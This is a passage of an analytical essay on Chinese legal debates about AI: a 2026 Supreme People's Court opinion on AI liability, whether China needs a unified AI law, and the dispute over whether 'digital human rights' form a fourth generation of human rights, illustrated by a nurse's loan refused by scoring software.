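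Qi limits the call for more duties to "legal technology", which seems to mean the way legislators draft rules. On that reading, the new duties would fall mostly on whoever runs the algorithm, so the call is less alarming than it could sound in a country whose government already asks a great deal of its citizens. Qi also proposes balancing the priority of rights with "kindness", but this is much vaguer, and it is hard to see how a court would apply it.

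Qi underrates the power of the state. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 bank depositors red. Many depositors were trying to recover frozen savings, and a red code kept a person off trains and out of public buildings. Here an algorithmic system took away people's freedom of movement, and the power behind it was vertical. Zhang's co-governance would address such cases only if the public could check officials as well as companies, and his abstract does not say whether it could.

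Zhang and Qi could still agree on much of a statute, because a people-centred order needs to impose duties on platforms, and the duties Qi proposes are meant to let people use their rights. They would probably disagree about how much a platform should help write the rules that bind it.

### The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued a 24-article opinion on disputes involving AI. Such opinions guide lower courts in applying existing law but do not change the statutes. Fang Jianzhong (方建中, 2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* ("Using the courts to fasten AI's seat belt"), calls it the country's first set of judicial rules on AI. China already had regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, but Fang says victims often could not enforce their rights because courts lacked clear rules for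 deciding such cases. This supports the part of Ma's diagnosis about the courts.

The rules on false output by generative AI are the most instructive for Zhang's theory. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells everyone who asks that a certain dentist has been convicted of fraud. The dentist finds out after three weeks, when patients have begun to cancel. As Xinhua (2026) describes the opinion in *法治护航 让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* ("With the law as escort, let AI run fast and steady"), the dentist can notify the company that provides the chatbot, which is liable for the harm if it fails to act promptly to stop the false claim. If the company acts promptly, this rule gives the dentist no compensation for the first three weeks. The dentist might still try to prove that the company had been careless earlier, but Fang thinks the test for fault needs more work.

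This is much like the safe harbour for copyright. The court has therefore applied a rule from the network age to one of the most typical problems of the intelligent society, which is some evidence against the claim that each stage needs a new kind of order. The rule doesn't fit perfectly, though, because a chatbot may repeat a false claim in different words, whereas a platform can delete a song. The company could block every question about the dentist, but then the chatbot couldn't give the surgery's opening hours either.

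If a rival dentist deliberately prompted the chatbot to make the claim, the rival is liable for the harm. The company is also liable if it ignores a notice to stop the output or block the instructions that produce it.

Other rules in the opinion protect people's faces and voices, and these are its clearest examples of people-centred law. Anyone who uses AI to make a recognisable digital double of a person, and uses or publishes it without consent, infringes that person's rights. The same goes for training a system on recordings of someone's voice to produce a recognisable imitation. Victims of fake sexual videos can ask for an injunction if delay would cause irreparable harm, and Fang notes that they can do so before a lawsuit begins. The court can then order both the AI company and the person who spread the video to act.

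A business is liable if it uses an algorithm to charge customers unreasonably different prices for the same thing and causes them damage. This would help the taxi passengers Ma describes if they can prove their claim. Two people rarely take the same ride at the same moment, so the company can usually say that demand had changed.

Fang summarises the approach to liability as fault-based. Developers, operators and users are liable according to how much control they had and how much they were to blame, and "AI generated it" is not a defence. If a car crashes with driver assistance switched on, the court divides the loss according to the faults of the driver and the product. Because liability stays with people and companies, this approach doesn't require giving AI legal personality.

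The opinion also supports innovation by allowing reduced liability, under certain conditions, for those responsible for open-source software, whose code anyone can use and change. Fang welcomes this as a way to encourage cooperation, but it may leave some victims with nobody to sue. This could happen if a hobbyist's free face-swapping tool has no safeguards and the user who misused it has disappeared. Fang adds that the limits of such exemptions are still unclear. The opinion also gives no uniform answer on whether AI output can have copyright or whether training on other people's works infringes their copyright.

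The opinion has some things in common with Zhang's five features, but neither Xinhua nor Fang credits him with influencing it. The resemblance is weak evidence that he did, because protecting the person while tolerating innovation is a standard aim in Chinese policy.

### One AI law, or several

According to Fu and colleagues, the 2026 legislative plan of the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for faster progress on comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI. They complain that existing rules each deal with a single problem or setting and that no higher law ties them together. But they say China is taking a gradual approach, legislating field by field first and passing a unified AI law when conditions are ready.

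Mei has doubts about passing such a law now, for three reasons. Legislators are still changing how they think about the subject. Law can respond to technology only to a limited extent and after a delay. Finally, a unified law for a new field would need its own subject matter and rules that fit together, but the algorithms Mei would put at its centre are still opaque, and the relation between humans and machines is still changing.

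Wang Yi (王怡, 2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* ("Rebuilding the purpose of AI legislation around trust"), wants a dedicated AI law anyway. Wang objects that the scattered rules leave gaps in some places and overlap in others. Wang also thinks legislators are stuck trading efficiency, safety and innovation against one another, and proposes making trust the purpose of the law so that the three can support each other. This works where the three goals do support each other, as when safer cars sell better. It doesn't settle the case of the face-swapping tool, because safeguards that would make victims trust it might also drive away the hobbyist who writes it.

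The legal scholar Li Shuguang (李曙光) makes a more practical case for acting quickly. At a meeting in Tianjin on 20 September 2026, which Chen Bin (陈彬, 2026) reported in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* ("Experts discuss the legal problems of the AI age"), Li said that AI was no longer just a tool for processing information but increasingly a system that acts in the world. Li called for a basic AI law to be passed soon and for mechanisms to identify AI agents, authorise them, record what they do and control them.

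Li's mechanisms are a good answer to Mei's worry about opaque algorithms, at least for software that shops or signs contracts. A statute could require each agent to carry the name of the person or company behind it, keep a log of its purchases and stop when its owner tells it to. None of this requires anyone to understand how the agent reached its decisions. The rules would also help sellers, because a shop that receives an order from software needs to know whom to bill.

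## Digital human rights and the dispute over them

In a people-centred legal order, people need some way to enforce their claims, and rights against whoever runs an algorithm could provide one. Digital human rights presumably serve this purpose in Zhang's theory, although he uses the phrase only as a keyword of his 2022 article and not in the abstract.

Zhang had made a bolder claim in 2019. Liu Zhiqiang (刘志强, 2021), a human rights scholar at Guangzhou University, traces the concept of digital human rights to Zhang's article on human rights jurisprudence from that year. In a footnote to *论"数字人权"不构成第四代人权* ("'Digital human rights' are not a fourth generation of human rights"), a long attack on the idea, Liu quotes Zhang as calling digital human rights "the core right leading the fourth generation of human rights".

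The title of Zhang's September 2019 newspaper article, roughly "No digital, no human rights", could mean that nobody can fully enjoy human rights today without digital access, or that a theory of human rights must now cover digital life. Zhang doesn't specify which rights he includes or who owes the corresponding duties, either in the title or in the sentence Liu Zhiqiang quotes. His reported remarks at the Beijing seminar in December 2023 don't clarify either point, because they were about Xi's global initiatives. The statement in the same news report that protecting digital human rights "has become a global issue" is Zhong's, not Zhang's.

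### Old rights, new rights and a new generation

Suppose a nurse applies through an app for a loan of 20,000 yuan. Software scores her from her phone and shopping records, and the app turns her down within seconds. Someone who says that this affects her digital human rights could mean any of these things:

- **Old human rights apply online.** The nurse has a right to equal treatment, and using software doesn't excuse the lender from respecting it.
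- **There are new rights about data and algorithms.** She may be entitled to see her score, to learn how the software reached it and to have a person reconsider.
- **The new rights form a fourth generation of human rights.** They would then rank beside free speech or the right to education as a historic addition to the list.

The claim about old rights is the least controversial. Southeast University (2021) surveyed research on digital human rights and found that Chinese scholars who wrote about "internet human rights" from 2008 on mostly saw these as familiar rights in a new setting. The United Nations took a similar position in a 2016 resolution. The philosopher Merten Reglitz, whose work the survey includes, thinks this is not enough and argues that internet access is itself a human right, which must be free of monitoring and censorship.

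Some Chinese supporters of new rights also want a right of access, but with a different emphasis. *数字人权的权利证成与实现路径* (2024, "Justifying and realising digital human rights") lists it alongside the right to be offline and the right to be forgotten, and proposes advancing digital human rights together with "digital sovereignty", which usually means a state's control over its own networks and data.

Ma accepts both new digital rights and a new generation of human rights. Gong Nan (2024), in a Russian-language article on human rights in a smart society, attributes to Ma six rights over data and information: to control it, know about it, express it, have fair access to it, keep it private and own it. Song and Ma (2022) refer to the new generation in their title, *Identifying the fourth generation of human rights in digital era*. Zhang also accepted a new generation, at least in 2019, and he presumably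 accepts some new rights, since the generation would otherwise be empty.

Ma holds that both the state and the platforms have duties. For example, a health authority must not leak the nurse's medical records, and the state must make private companies protect the data they collect. *论"数字化生活权"及其义务谱系* (2024, "The 'right to digital life' and its duties") proposes that the state provide material help and equal opportunities, chiefly for people whom digital life leaves behind. It is more cautious about platforms, whose duties it describes as still moving from morality into law.

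### Whether there is a fourth generation

The French jurist Karel Vasak sorted human rights into three generations in 1977. Civil and political rights, such as free speech, came first. Economic, social and cultural rights, such as the right to work, came second, and then rights that belong largely to groups, such as a people's right to development. Liu Zhiqiang uses this history to argue against a fourth generation:

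1. A generation is a pattern made up of who holds the rights, who owes the duties and how the two sides relate. The holders may be defending themselves against interference, cooperating to obtain something or struggling for recognition.
2. A new generation begins only when all these elements change and the existing pattern can no longer explain the new rights.
3. Individuals hold digital human rights, and states and companies owe the duties. The relation is partly defensive and partly cooperative.
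4. This is the pattern of the second generation, so digital human rights add content without starting a new generation.

Liu Zhiqiang gives two examples. Blacklists drawn from big data can treat people as guilty before anyone has proved it, which threatens the presumption of innocence, a first-generation right. Biased hiring software threatens the right to work, a second-generation right.

The second step of the argument has a weak point. Liu Zhiqiang himself holds that individuals were the rights-holders in both of the first two generations, and that only the duty-bearers and the relation changed. If a new generation requires all the elements to change, economic and social rights don't qualify as one. Relaxing that requirement would not by itself make digital human rights a fourth generation, because Liu finds nothing new in any of the elements, but it would leave room for a different test.

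Gong distinguishes the new generation of human rights by subject matter. Earlier generations dealt with people, property and conduct in the physical world, whereas the new rights deal with data. This criterion makes it too easy to create new generations. Broadcasting also gave the law a new subject, but nobody thinks it produced its own generation of human rights.

Other critics reject the premise that rights come in generations. *数字时代的"数字人权"之辩* (2024, "The debate on 'digital human rights' in the digital age") holds that Vasak's division of rights into generations breaks up a single system, in which freedoms drive industrial change while political participation and social rights correct its harms and protect the weak. Wu Dezhi, who thinks digital technology leaves the structure of industrial society in place, also denies that digital human rights bring a generational change. *The Functional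 Positioning of Digital Human Rights* (2026), a conference talk, criticizes the whole debate for, among other things, relying on the generational framework.

The label's political appeal may help explain why it survives. Gong calls the three-generation scheme Eurocentric but wants to add a fourth generation to it, partly because this would give non-Western countries more of a voice on human rights. Zhang Shuangshuang's *Entanglement, Not Mirror* presents digital human rights as a distinctive Chinese innovation with roots in Marxism and traditional Chinese philosophy.

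Zhang Wenxian seems to think that a new stage of society naturally comes with a new generation of rights. But his stages don't match Vasak's generations. Liu Zhiqiang links the three generations to the bourgeois revolutions, the socialist revolutions and the anti-colonial movements after the Second World War. Most of this history falls within what Zhang calls industrial society, so human rights apparently gained new generations without any change in the centre of the legal order. Even if he is right about the arrival of an intelligent society, that would not show that a fourth generation of rights had begun.

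### "Digital humanity" as a moral foundation

Liu Zhiqiang also denies that digital human rights are human rights, arguing that a legal human right must be based on a moral one. Moral human rights, on this view, rest on humanity, meaning whatever sets people apart from everything else. Supporters therefore need an account of humanity that fits the new rights. Liu Zhiqiang identifies one in Ma's description of natural persons turning into "information persons", who live in physical and virtual space at once.

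Liu Zhiqiang thinks this "digital humanity" creates three problems. If a person's data profile could learn and act independently, it might acquire rights that conflicted with the person's own. If humanity consists of features such as reason, imagination and judgement, an AI system that had them could claim human rights. And if people can remake humanity in digital form, it becomes harder to object to remaking it by editing genes. Liu prefers to combine Kant's view of people as rational and self-governing with Marx's view that human nature develops through social life.

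The other side can also draw on the Marxist half of that foundation. Zhang Shuangshuang treats digital humanity as an extension of people's social nature. On this view, protecting the nurse's messages and payment records protects her relations with other people, and there is no second, digital nurse to protect. Ma (2023), in *数字公民的身份确认及权利保障* ("Confirming the identity and protecting the rights of digital citizens"), similarly describes the digital citizen as the natural citizen's avatar and expression. Gong adds that any rights a country gives to robots are hard to describe as human rights.

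These replies answer the worry about independent profiles better than the worry about AI. If reason and judgement are what matter, giving AI's rights another name doesn't explain why only humans should have human rights. Meng and Yan (2024), in *Conception of Structural Integration of "Digital Human Rights"*, accept that the "information man" argument leads to paradoxes. They think digital human rights works better as a discourse than as a concept, and would keep it to bring scattered claims together. *A Further Study of the Deconstruction and Inquiry of "Digital Human Rights"* is more critical and objects that digital humanity would also expand people's obligations.

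A supporter of digital human rights could drop the idea of digital humanity. The nurse is an ordinary human being, and her moral claim against the lender, if she has one, is that a system is deciding something about her life without giving her a hearing. Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means can support that claim. Liu Zhiqiang's objection therefore defeats one argument for digital human rights, but the rights could have a more traditional basis.

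### The constitutional tests

China's constitution doesn't list any digital rights, so supporters who want them to be basic rights must show that the constitution implies them. Under Article 33, the state respects and protects human rights, but Liu Zhiqiang considers this too vague on its own, because people can describe almost any demand as a human right. Liu reads it together with Article 38, on personal dignity, and derives two tests for an unlisted basic right. The right must express human dignity, which centres on people's ability to decide for themselves. It must also be indispensable to survival and development, at a level that society can support.

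Liu Zhiqiang thinks only control over one's own data passes the dignity test. The rest of Ma's list mainly protects relations between private parties, and the Civil Code already covers most of it. But control over data fails the other test, because people need it less than education, healthcare, work or housing. Liu Zhiqiang argues that even education depends more on admission, fees, teachers and fair exams than on anything digital. The tests reflect a concern that writing every urgent demand into the constitution would widen the state's powers and devalue human rights.

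The survival test is very strict. The constitution expressly protects artistic creation, which most people could survive without. Liu Zhiqiang could answer that only unlisted rights have to pass the test, but it is odd to require an implied right to be more vital than some of the written ones. When arguing against a fourth generation of human rights, Liu Zhiqiang also says that companies already had some human rights duties in the second. That makes it less clear why a dispute with a platform should be left to the Civil Code.

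Lawmakers have since moved a little towards the supporters. In August 2021, months after Liu Zhiqiang's article appeared, China passed its Personal Information Protection Law. The final text says the law rests on the constitution, and the committee that reviewed the draft cited the constitution's clauses on human rights and dignity. This connected data protection to the same two clauses that Liu Zhiqiang combines, though it did not create a new basic right. The European Union had already gone further by listing data protection in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, without announcing a fourth generation of human rights.

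### The refused loan

Liu Zhiqiang's argument is stronger if the nurse's file contains the unpaid debt of someone with the same name. The Civil Code already lets her see her credit assessment, object to it and ask for a correction, so she needs a quick answer from the lender rather than a new human right.

The case is harder if the data are accurate, because she then has nothing to correct. Perhaps the software marks down people who move house often, and she has moved for work three times in two years. The Personal Information Protection Law lets her ask for an explanation and refuse a decision made by software alone if it has a major effect on her interests. She can use this right without showing discrimination, so it is more than an online application of the old right to equal treatment. This supports the claim that there are new rights, although an ordinary statute was enough to create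 this one.

The lender might reply that the effect is minor because she can borrow elsewhere. She could then use a human rights argument to persuade a court to read the statute generously, but the argument could not replace the statute. In 2016 the Supreme People's Court told judges in civil cases not to base judgments on the constitution, though they may discuss its principles.

Gao Yifei's (高一飞) intermediate position suits these limits well. In *數字時代的人權何以重要* ("Why human rights matter in the digital age"), Gao treats digital human rights as a standard for judging technology, centred on human autonomy, and suggests that courts might use it. A judge using this standard could ask how much of the nurse's life depends on the score. One refused loan might not be enough to justify human review, but the case for it would be much stronger if landlords and employers used the same score.

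A right to review does little for people if an employee merely confirms the software's answer. They are still, as Ma describes them, absent from the algorithmic decisions made about them. Gianclaudio Malgieri's comparison of European laws, which Southeast University's survey includes, shows that legislatures can require more. EU law lets people give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. France and Hungary add a right to an explanation of the algorithmic decision, while Ireland and the United Kingdom have rules that can require an explanation when a challenge fails. A reviewer who had to explain why moving house made the nurse a bad risk would help her more than classing digital rights as a fourth generation of human rights.
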